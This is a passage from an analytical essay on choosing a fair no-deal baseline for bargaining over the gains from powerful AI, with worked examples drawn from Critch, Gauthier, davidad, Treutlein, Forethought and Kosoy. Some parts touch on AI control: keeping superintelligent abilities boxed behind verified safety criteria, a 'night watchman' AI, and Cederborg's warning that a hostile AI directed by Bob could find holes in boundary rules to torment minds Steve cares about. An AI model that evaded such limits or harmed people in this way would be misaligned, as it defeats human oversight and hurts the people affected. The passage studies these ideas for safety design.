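A weak lock helps only a little. Once Ada would have to spend more on breaking in than the 20 units she would take, she would rather stay at home, and the split jumps to 50–50. If she can commit to breaking in regardless, as in Nash's threat game, the threat still gets her more than half until she would have to spend 40 units.

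If Critch's method relied only on barriers and conventions that already exist, it would set Ben's fallback at 10. That may be a good prediction, but it rewards Ada for being able to rob him. To raise Ben's fallback back to 30, Critch needs the hypothetical agreement to respect boundaries.

### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier had already tried to keep robbery out of the baseline. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) rejects both James Buchanan's view that the baseline is whatever would happen without cooperation and John Harsanyi's view that it is the outcome of the parties' threats. Gauthier's own condition, the "proviso", comes from John Locke by way of Robert Nozick. It forbids people to improve their own situation through dealings that worsen someone else's.

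*Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains that you can tell whether you have made someone worse off by comparing their situation with what they could have expected in your absence. Without Ada, Ben would have 30 units. If Ada takes 20 of them, she improves her position at his expense, so the proviso excludes it and the baseline returns to (30, 30), with or without a lock.

The proviso doesn't require anyone to help. If Ben could grow nothing alone, Ada would owe him nothing, and a baseline of (30, 0) would give her 65 units and him 35.

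Gauthier argues that rational people would accept the proviso because cooperation without it tends to be unstable. Such cooperation depends on ideology, historical accident and differences in technology, all of which can change. If Ben accepts 32.5 units because he has no lock, he will want a new deal as soon as he buys one. This argument is weaker when the bargain is over a very powerful AI, because if the AI can enforce the first deal forever, the stronger side needn't worry that Ben might get a lock later.

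Lehning objects that Gauthier's theory is supposed to derive morality from agreement, yet it gives people rights to their bodies, abilities and labour before they have agreed on anything. Lehning would add an earlier agreement to settle those rights, but the parties to it would need a baseline too. Koons (1994) treats fairness as a coordination problem and uses this to criticise Gauthier's defence of the Lockean baseline. If fairness is a coordination problem, more than one baseline could presumably work once everyone expected it, as with Friedman's property lines.

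Gauthier later stopped treating morality as a bargaining problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, his revised theory of 2013 maximises the smallest proportionate gain that any party gets from cooperating. That gain is measured from what the party would have without any benefits of cooperation, so the theory still needs a baseline.

### Who already owns what

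A secure boundary protects whatever is inside it. Suppose both homes are secure, but Ada's land yields 50 units and Ben's yields 10. They still split a gain of 40 equally, which gives her 70 and him 30. Ben did slightly better, with 32.5, when he had good land but no lock on his home. A person with no home has nowhere to go if talks fail and would start from close to nothing.

Gauthier accepts this kind of inequality because he thinks an impartial starting point has to reflect real differences between people. Lehning replies that any unfairness in the starting position is likely to carry over into the result of the bargaining. Rawls, as Lehning reports, saw no point in working out what each person would have had outside society. This is a serious problem for a bargain among eight billion people, because very few of them could feed themselves with only what lies within their own boundaries.

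An enormous pot makes ordinary differences in wealth fairly harmless, but only if the AI's output is not already inside somebody's boundary. Suppose everyone who goes home has their own AI, which makes all land a thousand times as productive. The baseline becomes (50,000, 10,000), and the gap grows from 40 units to 40,000. The designer therefore has to decide whether owning a field includes owning what an AI could one day produce with it.

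Some boundaries are in the wrong place to begin with. A commenter on Critch's post cited software patents and national borders that don't match how the people living there would group themselves. Others in the discussion agreed that people sometimes announce a boundary to manipulate others. Critch's definition excludes boundaries that exist only in someone's opinion, but not badly drawn borders that armies enforce.

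Skin is an easier boundary to settle than property. A comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* notes that the limits of property and towns depend on local law and custom, so several answers may be workable and somebody has to choose. The commenter sees this as an advantage because an AI could simply enforce the boundaries that the law already protects, but the AI would then also enforce the law's mistakes.

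### Harm that crosses no boundary

Ada can hurt Ben without setting foot on his land. Suppose a stream runs through her garden and then his. If she diverts it, she grows 5 units more and he grows 20 fewer. The baseline is then (35, 10), and the bargain gives her 62.5 units and him 37.5. Gauthier's proviso handles this better than a rule against trespass because, on Lehning's account, it requires people to compensate others fully for the effects of their actions. Ada would owe Ben 20 units for a gain of 5, so she would leave the stream alone.

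A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raised a list of awkward cases for the idea, and davidad answered them. Davidad's definition uses a simplified model of how a person normally interacts with the world. An action crosses the person's boundary if it makes the model's predictions less accurate.

| Action | Does it cross a boundary, in davidad's view? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not, since speech arrives through the senses in the usual way |
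| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not |
| Keeping a cure from a dying person | Definitely not, since this only omits a benefit |
| Encasing an occupied house in concrete | Probably, since people can normally walk out |
| Offering a bad trade to someone whom an advertisement has just influenced | Definitely not |
| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe |

Davidad called advertising a weak point of protected boundaries and wanted more rules against psychological harm. One option was to ban superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Food and medicine matter more for a baseline. If the fallback protects only boundaries, whoever controls the food supply can push everyone else's baseline down to starvation without breaking a rule.

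In Cederborg's example, Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he has an AI create and torment minds that Steve would care about. Nobody tells Steve. His body, his home and everything he sees and hears stay the same. Bob doesn't need to look inside Steve's boundary, because he remembers Steve well enough to know which minds to create.

Steve would never find out what happens to those minds, but he still cares about it, and a perfect delegate represents that concern. If the fallback lets everybody take a powerful AI home, Steve's delegate has to consider what Bob might do there and make concessions to prevent it.

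A designer could ban this trick. Cederborg doubts that such patches would help much against a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve, because the AI could find holes no human would think of. He compares this to keeping an AI in a box by closing every exit people can find. He likes the idea of boundaries and thinks they may be useful against other dangers, so his objection applies only where a capable AI is already hostile. That can happen in a fallback where Bob's AI does whatever Bob wants. If the fallback contains no powerful AI, Bob has far fewer ways to get around Steve's boundary.

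### What happens behind other people's walls

Boundaries protect people well against straightforward cruelty. In the example with five people, a cake and a sadist, if everyone's fallback is to go home with four slices, the sadist can no longer spank anyone. The others therefore don't have to give up slices to prevent it, and the sadist gets four slices instead of the 12 that the lottery gave. Eight fanatics would also lose their leverage over billions of heretics, as long as punishing the heretics would require crossing a boundary.

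People who object to what others do in their own homes are harder to deal with. Suppose Ada practises a religion at home that is worth 5 units to her, and Ben minds it as much as losing 20 units. The baseline is again (35, 10). Under the bargain, Ada gives up her religion and gets 62.5 units of food, while Ben gets 37.5. In effect, he gives her 12.5 units to stop.

One commenter on Critch's post saw a link with the Coase theorem, according to which people can bargain to an efficient result if property rights are clearly defined. Here, the boundary determines who must compensate whom. Ada has the right to practise her religion, so Ben has to compensate her if he wants her to stop.

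The bargaining rule treats the religion and the stream alike, though most of us would say Ben has a fair complaint about the stream but not about the religion. The rule also gives Ada a reason to take up whatever private habit Ben would give up the most to end.

Gregg, who insists on punishing heretics, wouldn't accept any compensation for leaving them alone. In a reply to Critch, Cederborg argues that people like Gregg would also reject any fallback that keeps heretics safe at home, while heretics would reject any fallback that doesn't. This is a good reason not to expect everyone to approve of the baseline. A designer could still stipulate that heretics are safe, and Cederborg thinks any acceptable arrangement has to disappoint people like Gregg. But Gregg can still veto the bargain if it requires everyone to gain.

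Rawls and Gauthier avoided the problem by setting aside envy and spite as irrational, arguing that such feelings make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that this narrows the theory considerably, since the feelings are common.

### Tighter boundaries after each failure

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1*, suggests that there could be a series of fallbacks instead of one. The parties first bargain with all their boundaries intact. If that fails, the encounter moves a step from trade towards conflict, and they bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries. Nesov thinks this might repeat after each failure until the parties can no longer judge how good or bad an outcome is, and finds it unclear what would happen after that.

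Having several boundaries that can fail separately is more realistic than having a single one that either holds or fails. Countries that fail to agree on trade usually have several stages to go through before they invade each other. Separate boundaries also mean that a dispute about property lines needn't put anyone's life at risk, because the boundary protecting people's bodies can hold after the one protecting their property has failed.

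But people can look ahead. Suppose Ada and Ben first bargain with their homes and gardens protected, which gives them 50 units each. If they fail to agree, they may raid each other's gardens but not each other's houses. Ada is the better raider, so this fallback leaves her with 20 units and Ben with 5. Bargaining from there gives her 57.5 units and him 42.5. She therefore does better by letting the first talks fail, unless the escalation destroys more than 15 of the 100 units they could produce together. The outer boundary holds only if the stronger side would lose more than it gains by crossing it. Otherwise, the fallback that protects only houses already determines the first bargain.

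### Boundaries as limits on what the AI may do

Davidad would use boundaries more narrowly, to specify what an AI must not do rather than how to divide the gains from AI. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes a proposal to keep superintelligent abilities in a box and accept only limited-task plans that verifiably meet safety criteria. One criterion is that a plan must not violate the natural boundaries of humans. The AI would not have to care about humans for their own sake.

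*boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a collection of davidad's statements, also describes a "night watchman", an AI that guarantees everyone's basic security and does nothing else. People could then have AIs of their own, because the watchman would stop them from going to war. It would score each citizen's situation by how badly their boundaries had been violated and how far they fell short of basic access to natural resources. The worst individual score would be the score for the whole world, with zero as the best possible.

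Victor, whom ten million people hate, would be much safer under this rule than under Nash bargaining. Hurting him would lower the worst result, and his enemies' pleasure would not count. But if one serious violation is unavoidable, the rule gives the watchman no reason to prevent smaller violations against anybody else, because they don't change the worst result.

A night watchman could provide the protection that Critch's fallback needs, since it would in effect lock Ben's door. But people would have to agree to build it before it could protect them, and they would then be relying on a single system that must never fail.

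Davidad accepts that boundaries alone are not enough and would add a short list of goals, such as clean water and air. These goals would address some harms that cross no boundary, but not the withheld cure. Boundaries can protect against violence and pandemics, but probably not against cancer, because it grows inside the boundary. A strict guardian might even stop a surgeon from removing a consenting patient's tumour. Critch envisions broader "boundary protocols" that would cover consent. Davidad thought these would be strictly better if they worked, but did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

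A rough protected zone may be good enough for safety. Davidad hoped to find a property that requires more than not killing everyone but less than everything humanity would endorse on reflection. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* calls its aim "bare minimum safety" and leaves good outcomes in the wider world for later.

One commenter there doubted that even this much is possible. The commenter suspected that any precise definition would either leave easy ways to torture or destroy someone without crossing a boundary, or draw boundaries so widely that people crossed each other's all the time. In the second case, implied consent alone would determine which crossings were acceptable. This is a strong reason not to treat boundaries as a guarantee, but a limit that prevented most killings would still be worth having.

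A cautious AI can work with a rough zone by staying well away from doubtful cases, but a rough zone is less useful as a baseline because a bargaining rule needs a number for what each person would have at home. If the designer can't decide whether Ben's boundary includes the stream, Ben's share could be 37.5 or 50.

### Finding boundaries with mathematics

Most attempts to define boundaries precisely use the Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the statistical influence between a system and its surroundings. A person's blanket consists roughly of what they sense and what they do. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests measuring a violation by how much information crosses the blanket from outside.

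Researchers have since developed related tools, mostly for other purposes. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) treats an object's boundary as something that can change over time and that an algorithm can infer. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines a "boundaried Markov process", which applies a similar idea to agents that are part of a larger computation.

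Neither tool settles who should be a party to the bargain. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes Markov blankets nested inside one another, with social groups and colonies possibly having their own. A person and the nation they live in could then both have boundaries, and counting both might give some people two shares. *A Matter of Time* (2026) cautions that having a Markov blanket doesn't make a system alive, autonomous or an agent. An algorithm may find the boundaries, but the designer still has to decide which ones deserve protection.

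Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, but this may not be possible even for a single cell. In the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, one participant observed that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane; the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. It is hard to explain why only the virus counts as an attack without mentioning what is good for the cell or what it would prefer.

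Boundaries are easier to specify for machines, because an engineer can decide what may pass. David "Davidad" Dalrymple runs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he describes turning the programme towards general tools for mathematical assurance. His leading candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall, which would protect internet connections between critical systems.

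*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) argues that people who hand over some of their autonomy to an intelligent tool "pull in" their Markov blanket, because they no longer control certain actions or attend to certain signals. If an AI inferred people's boundaries from their behaviour, it could conclude that someone with a delegate has a smaller boundary than someone without one, and so exclude the decisions that the person had trusted the delegate to make.

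## A fallback everyone would have accepted without talking

If Ben has no lock and no convention protects his home, Critch's method can protect it only through an acausal agreement between Ben and Ada. Parties reach such an agreement without communicating, by each working out what the others would accept. If the idea works, a designer could use protected homes as the baseline without imposing them on anyone, because everybody would in a sense have consented already.

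### How two strangers could agree

*Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) gives the example of two civilisations that can't exchange messages. One cares about animal welfare and the other about beautiful paperclips, wherever these exist. The first could make some paperclips, and the second could give some animals happy lives.

Suppose Alice decides for the first civilisation and Bob for the second. Doing a favour leaves the giver 1 unit worse off and the recipient 3 units better off. Alice can work out that Bob would refuse to do a favour for nothing but would accept an exchange of favours, which would leave each of them 2 units better off. Bob can reason about Alice in the same way. If she thinks he reasons much as she does, her own decision to help is evidence that he will help too. Helping is worthwhile only if this evidence raises the probability that he will help by more than 1/3, because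 she gives up 1 unit for a chance of gaining 3.

People often imagine Alice simulating Bob, who is simulating Alice, and so on without end. Critch argues that proofs are a cheaper method. Let x stand for "Alice and Bob both help", and suppose each of them knows that both follow this policy: help if you can prove that a proof of x would make x true. Payor's lemma, a short result in logic, then shows that both will help:

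1. If x is true, then "a proof of x would make x true" holds trivially.
2. Anyone with a proof of x could therefore extend it into a proof of that second statement.
3. Under their policies, a proof of the second statement makes both of them help. So a proof of x really would make x true.
4. Alice and Bob can both follow steps 1 to 3, which gives them the proof their policies ask for, and they help.

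They would both accept deals other than a one-for-one exchange, because either of them would gain even from doing two favours in return for one. To settle on the same deal without talking, they need a Schelling point, an option that stands out so much that each expects the other to choose it.

They also need to know what happens without a deal. Alice compared the exchange with both of them doing nothing. If Bob would otherwise do her 5 units of harm, she might accept a much worse exchange. So even a silent agreement depends on a baseline, and using such an agreement to choose humanity's baseline has the same problem as Lehning's earlier agreement on rights.

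### Why boundaries might be the obvious choice

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch uses the "veil of ignorance" that Rawls made famous, behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Critch suggests that if the parties would have chosen behind the veil to respect each other's boundaries, they "might have already acausally agreed upon a social convention to protect the membranes".

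With secure homes, Ada and Ben got 50 units each. When Ada could rob Ben, she got 67.5 and he got 32.5. Someone with an even chance of being either of them would average 50 units under both rules. Behind the veil, people therefore have a reason to prefer secure homes only if they dislike gambling on a bad position, or if they expect some talks to fail, since an actual robbery destroys 5 units. Most people would probably have both reasons, especially if the bad position were much worse than Ben's.

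*Acausal normalcy* adds that boundaries stand out. Critch expects a norm of getting consent before entering someone's home to appeal to a much wider range of civilisations than a norm of copying each season's fashions. In the comments, Critch explains that a boundary such as skin or a fence exists whatever anyone thinks of it, so it is easy to imagine many others reflecting on the same norm.

Wei Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms instead of working out their ultimate values and merging them into one utility function. Critch replied that they would first have to decide how to merge, for example by multiplying or adding utilities, and how to handle a party that had exaggerated its preferences to exploit the merger. This is a good reply, since multiplying gains requires a baseline, but it shows only that something has to come before the merger, and respect for boundaries is just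 one candidate. Wei Dai also suspected that many of the parties might be unaligned AIs that other civilisations had built by accident, which would make their expectations even harder to guess.

A later reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found the central role of boundaries plausible but unproven, and doubted that searching for proofs is practical outside toy problems. Most civilisations might share a norm we would never think of, such as a ban on logarithmic spirals. The reviewer's more worrying point for a baseline is that the usual argument for being nice to others, that they will then be nice to you, matters less to someone nobody can threaten. Once Ada knows she is the one with the lock, she has less reason than Ben to honour an agreement they never made.

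### What a veil can hide

In the reply to Critch, Cederborg adds that a veil of ignorance wouldn't get Gregg and a heretic such as Carol to accept the same fallback. Gregg's view of heretics is central to who he is, so he would still hold it behind the veil. A veil that removed it would turn him into someone Gregg would find abhorrent, and that person's consent would not be Gregg's.

The objection depends on what the veil hides. If it hides only wealth and power, people like Ada have a reason to protect the weak, but Gregg wants heretics punished whichever position he ends up in.

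If the veil also hides people's values, each of them could turn out to be Gregg or Carol. Suppose 1% of people are like Gregg and regard everyone else as a heretic. A person with an equal chance of being anyone would protect the heretics, unless each Gregg minds their safety more than 99 times as much as each heretic minds being punished. This calculation compares different people's utilities, which have no common unit. It also persuades only people who feel bound by a choice made in ignorance of their own values, and Gregg doesn't. A designer can use it to argue for protecting Carol, but can't claim that Gregg agreed.

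### Settling for less than unanimity

One Gregg and one Carol are enough to rule out unanimity. Cederborg also argues that no fallback would be acceptable even to a large majority, but that claim depends on how many people are like Gregg. If 80 people out of 8 billion were, the other 99.999999% could still accept a fallback that protects everyone. A fallback would fail a 95% standard only if more than 5% of people refused it.

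Cederborg's evidence is that the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell appears across many cultures, religions and periods. He presumes that the duty to punish heretics passes to the AI once believers find that no one else will do it. But many believers expect God to do it, and they could leave it to him. Cederborg's reply therefore seems to rule out unanimity but not near-unanimity.

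Near-unanimity has a different weakness, because a 95% standard lets everyone else overrule 400 million people, whether they object to others being safe or to being in danger themselves. A fallback that left a hated minority unprotected could therefore pass as easily as one that disappointed Gregg.

Under a third standard, the baseline is whatever norm stands out most. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) asks which answer to a moral question would be most common if everyone were trying to give the most common answer. Two people who have to meet in Paris with no working phones will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, whether or not they like it there. The more people are trying to meet, the more confident each can be about where most of them will go.

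Critch applies this test to an imagined population drawn from every kind of successful civilisation, and argues that its members would answer that stealing is bad. Everyone can see that the case for this answer is short, because anyone with plans needs stable control over some resources, while the case for "stealing is good" needs contrived assumptions. Critch expects the same population to favour stable resource boundaries, and to prefer bargaining and consent to seizure.

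Cederborg's objection has much less force here because nobody has a veto. Critch distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing it or following it. Gregg could correctly predict that most people would answer "leave everyone safe at home" and still reject that answer. His correct prediction falls well short of consent, and it wouldn't stop him from attacking people.

The standard also doesn't specify enough for a designer to set a baseline. Critch's norms hold only with all else equal, so theft counts against a plan, but the norms don't specify the exceptions. Everyone could agree that boundaries matter and still disagree about whether the stream is inside Ben's boundary.

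The wording of the question also matters. One commenter on *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal* imagined a civilisation that happily robs outsiders. It would find the question about stealing unnatural and split it into two with equally obvious answers: stealing from your own group is bad, and stealing from outsiders is good. Gregg could likewise agree that hurting people is bad but treat heretics as a separate question. Critch replies that even such a civilisation could see that larger groups that include the outsiders would have norms against stealing. This reply is more persuasive for groups that might one day cooperate than for Gregg, who wants nothing from heretics except their suffering.

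### The no-deal outcome when nobody negotiates

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formalizes this idea as a bargaining problem. Evidential cooperation is the kind of exchange Alice and Bob made, in which distant agents with different values each treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a Schelling point. That solution needs a disagreement point, but these agents have no talks that could break down, because each one just forms beliefs about the others and acts.

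In the full model, agents know their own values and circumstances and assign probabilities to everyone else's. One candidate for the disagreement point is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best by its own values, given those probabilities. If the payoffs that different agents produce simply add up, each agent in this equilibrium ignores the others.

A simpler example of Treutlein's, without the uncertainty, shows how this baseline works. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's payoff is the number of units that the two of them spend on her goals. Bob's returns diminish: k units from either person add √(2k) to his payoff. If they ignore each other, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under Nash bargaining from that baseline, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which raises Alice's payoff to about 11.31 and Bob's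 to about 3.84.

The other candidate is the threat point from Nash's threat game. Treutlein shows that bargaining from it can leave someone worse off than if no one had cooperated. In Treutlein's example, Alice and Bob get 3 each if both simply pursue their own goals. They could cooperate and get 4 each, or choose a plan that gives Alice 2 and Bob 5. Bob can also harm Alice, leaving her with −3 and himself with 2.

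| No-deal outcome | Baseline (Alice, Bob) | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pursue their own goals | 3, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob carries out his threat | −3, 2 | 2.5 | 4.75 |

With the threat point as the baseline, Nash bargaining selects a lottery with a 75% chance of the plan that favours Bob. Alice's expected payoff is 2.5, half a unit less than she would get if no one had ever thought of cooperating.

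Agents could reach such an outcome even without talking, because Treutlein proves that it is a "dependency equilibrium": there are consistent beliefs about how the agents' choices are correlated under which each agent's choice is the best available. If Alice believes that her holding out would coincide with Bob's harmful action, she does better to accept 2.5.

Treutlein still doubts that threats belong in the model, because nobody makes an explicit threat, people often can't commit to carrying one out, and rational agents should perhaps refuse to give in to coercion. These are reasons to prefer the first row of the table, but they don't follow from the mathematics.

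The Bayesian Nash equilibrium has its own problem as a baseline when there are more than two parties. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players who ignore each other get 5, 5 and 15. A plan that includes everyone could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two players can get 8 each by working together, which leaves the third with 5. They therefore have no reason to accept a baseline that guarantees the third player 15.

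Treutlein proves that, if payoffs add up, there is always a deal that no group would want to leave, even if outsiders can form their own coalitions but can't make threats. In this example, one such deal gives the players 8, 8 and 5. Starting the bargain from that kind of deal would keep the result stable, but it would leave the third player 10 units worse off than if the players had all ignored each other, so stability conflicts here with protecting the person left out.

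### Whether capable agents reason alike

Evidential cooperation relies on parties who reason similarly. DiGiovanni questioned this in 2026 while examining why two AIs with fully credible commitments might still make incompatible demands. One hope is that both AIs follow a decision theory that allows acausal reasoning, so that each treats making a fair demand as bringing about a fair demand from the other.

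DiGiovanni replies that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, the whole process of getting from evidence to a choice. They might model the situation differently, notice different facts about each other, or take different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too long. DiGiovanni thinks it is more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, each able to predict only its own members accurately. Past behaviour might not help much with prediction, because an AI will have revised its beliefs about others and may never have faced such high stakes.

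DiGiovanni's earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, adds that agreeing to cooperate doesn't settle which of several efficient outcomes to choose. Ada's and Ben's delegates might both decide, without talking, to respect boundaries. If Ada's delegate assumes that she may divert the stream, it expects a 62.5–37.5 split, while Ben's expects 50–50 if it assumes that she may not. Their demands add up to 112.5 units out of 100, even though both delegates sincerely accept the same norm.

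This argument is strongest for AIs that rival developers build separately. If one developer built all eight billion delegates, they could easily share a procedure and would probably settle on the same baseline. But that baseline would result from how the developer built them, and it would be odd to say their clients had accepted it. Safe Pareto improvements could still make a clash over the stream less harmful because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, they don't require the parties to agree on what is fair.

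### Signing a real agreement early

Real people can also negotiate a deal before they know how powerful they will be. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines agreements that parties could sign before or early in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly accelerates its own development. In the main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep 1.

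Forethought assumes that both countries value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. A gamble with equal chances of 10,000 units or 1 is then worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 100. If they agree to share, each can have 5,000.

This agreement also has a baseline, which is the race itself. Applying Nash bargaining to Forethought's figures shows how much the timing matters:

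| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Stronger side's share | Weaker side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 8,850 | 1,150 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9,850 | 150 |

When one side has a 90% chance of winning the race, both sides would still prefer an even split to racing, but the stronger side can hold out for more. Once the race is over, the winner has no reason to offer anything. Signing early therefore works like a veil of ignorance, but the deal is fair only to the extent that the parties don't know who will win. A country that already had a 99% chance of winning when the talks began would get nearly everything.

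The veil also hides only who will have power, so Gregg already knows before the race what he wants done to heretics. Forethought does consider contracts about moral questions, in which two people agree on payments that depend on what an AI arbiter eventually concludes. Such a contract could appeal to someone who isn't sure that heretics deserve punishment, but Gregg is sure that they do.

Enforcement is the main practical difficulty. Acausal agreements rely on each side's reasoning, but a signatory who becomes certain of winning can simply break a treaty, and no higher authority exists to stop it. Sanctions and a bad reputation matter little to a country that is about to control almost everything. Forethought suggests several remedies:

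- The two countries could grow in step, with each able to retaliate against small violations. This fails if one of them can build a decisive technology in secret.
- Each could hand some decisions to AI systems that will enforce the deal even against their own side, if the other side can verify that they work.
- They could jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the treaty.
- They could agree for 20 years at a time. But the next round of talks would reflect whatever power each side had gained by then, and both might race to prepare for it.

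Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

Forethought's main objection to early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing, cancelling deals that were clearly foolish from the start, and limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. With a 10% limit, early deals could fix at most a tenth of what each person ends up with, and the rest would still need a baseline.

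In arguing for early deals, Forethought also assumes that they leave nobody else worse off. A treaty dividing all future resources between the United States and China would meet that condition only if everyone else could expect nothing from the race anyway. More than six billion people live in other countries, and they wouldn't be parties to the treaty even hypothetically, as people are in an imagined agreement behind a veil.

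## Leaving out one person at a time: Kosoy's recursive baseline

A treaty between two countries would leave most of humanity out of the bargain for good. Kosoy's own proposal also leaves people out, but only in imagination and one at a time, and everybody is a party to the final deal. The proposal is recursive, which means that the best outcome for a group depends on the best outcomes for slightly smaller groups:

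1. The best outcome for one person is whatever that person most prefers.
2. For a larger group, imagine a world without one of its members and find the best outcome for the rest. Repeat this for every member.
3. Each person's baseline is the lowest payoff they get in any of these worlds, including the one in which they don't exist.
4. The best outcome for the whole group is the result of Nash bargaining from these baselines.

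In symbols, the baseline of person i in a group P is

dᵢ(P) = the minimum, over every j in P, of uᵢ(best outcome for P without j)

where uᵢ is person i's utility. If a smaller group has several equally good outcomes, the one that is worst for person i counts.

Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing 100 units. In a world without Ada, Ben would take everything, so her baseline is 0. Ben's is 0 for the same reason, and they split the units evenly. Nothing changes if Ada already owns 40 of the units, because Ben would have those too in a world without her. The ROSE value gave her 70 in that case. The ability to harm Ben wouldn't help her either. Kosoy thinks threats don't affect the outcome, since the definition doesn't involve maximin payoffs or equilibria.

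For selfish people, this amounts to the extinction baseline, because their lowest payoff comes from not existing. So it gives the same odd advantage to people who don't much mind dying. The recursion makes a difference only when some people care what happens to others, whether they wish them well or ill.

### Why the minimum is needed

A person's lowest payoff usually comes from the world without them. But if that world alone determined their baseline, each person's baseline would come from a different world, and there might be no plan that gives everybody at least their baseline.

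*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) gives an example in which three identical countries decide how much to cut pollution. Each cut benefits all three equally, but only the country that makes it pays for it. If all three cooperate, each gets a payoff of 3.464. If one leaves while the other two keep cooperating, the one that leaves gets 3.495, because it still benefits from the others' cuts and spends less on its own. Three baselines of 3.495 add up to more than the countries can produce together, so no deal could meet all three.

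Taking the minimum solves this. When one country leaves, the two that remain get only 2.886 each. With that as everyone's baseline, a deal is possible again, and each country gets 3.464. The same reasoning works for any group. The best outcome for the group without one particular member is feasible, and it gives everyone at least their baseline.

The minimum doesn't make anyone want to stay, though. Vohra and Ray predict that one of the three countries will leave and the other two will carry on without it. A designer can set the baseline at 2.886, but each country would still do better by being the one that leaves.

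### One person who wants nobody to exist

With extinction as the baseline, one person who wanted nobody to exist could block every plan. Kosoy tested the recursive baseline on this case. The example has n selfish people, who each get 1 for existing and 0 otherwise, and one hostile person, whose payoff is minus the number of people who exist.

In the world without the hostile person, all n selfish people live. Nothing could be worse for the hostile person, whose baseline is therefore −n. Each selfish person's baseline is 0. If every selfish person exists with probability p, the hostile person's gain over the baseline is n − np, and the Nash product is

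pⁿ × n(1 − p)

Raising p by a small amount increases the first factor by a proportion n/p and reduces the second by a proportion 1/(1 − p). The product is largest where these are equal, which gives

p = n/(n + 1)

Each selfish person has a 1/(n + 1) chance of not existing, so the expected loss is n/(n + 1) lives, slightly less than one. In a population of 8 billion, each person's risk would be about one in 8 billion. The hostile person can no longer block anything, because they prefer any concession to a world where everybody lives.

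This result depends on Nash bargaining. Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining would give each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. That fraction is p for the selfish people and 1 − p for the hostile person, so p would be one half. A single hostile person would then cause 4 billion deaths in expectation.

### Altruists, and what happens to a missing person

Kosoy also replaced the selfish people with altruists, each of whose payoff is the number of altruists who exist. The published result is that the expected number of survivors rises to

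(1 − 1/(n + 1)!) × n

where (n + 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n + 1. With two altruists, this gives 5/3. But the definition gives a slightly different answer if people who have been removed really don't exist:

- With one altruist and the hostile person, the altruist's baseline is 0 and the hostile person's is a world with one survivor. If A is the expected number of survivors, the product is A(1 − A), which is largest at A = 1/2.
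- With two altruists, each has a baseline of 1/2, from the world where one altruist is missing. The hostile person's baseline is a world with two survivors. The product is (A − 1/2)²(2 − A), which is largest at A = 1.5.

The published formula follows if removing an altruist means only that the outcome is chosen without regard to their wishes, so that they can still exist. One altruist and the hostile person then bargain over two lives, and the product A(2 − A) is largest at A = 1. With A = 1 as the altruists' baseline, the next product is (A − 1)²(2 − A), which is largest at A = 5/3.

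In a large population, the difference hardly matters to the altruists, since the expected loss is a tiny fraction of one life either way. They do better than selfish people because an altruist's fallback is a world where almost everyone is still alive, which is a much stronger bargaining position than getting nothing.

### When there are many hostile people

Kosoy's published example has only one hostile person, but the definition also gives an answer for several. Suppose there are k of them, all wanting as few selfish people as possible to exist, and let pₖ be each selfish person's chance of existing. When we leave out one hostile person, the other k − 1 are still there and have already won concessions. Each hostile person's baseline is therefore a world with n × pₖ₋₁ survivors, and the product to maximise is

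pⁿ × (n × pₖ₋₁ − n × p)ᵏ

This is largest at p = pₖ₋₁ × n/(n + k). Starting from p₀ = 1 and adding one hostile person at a time, we get

pₖ = n/(n + 1) × n/(n + 2) × … × n/(n + k) ≈ e^(−k²/2n)

The first hostile person costs about one life, the second about two more, the third about three more, and so on for as long as the total is small. With 8 billion selfish people, the losses look like this:

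| Hostile people | Chance that a selfish person exists | Expected lives lost | Lives lost with the maximin baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 99.99996% | 3,240 | 80 |
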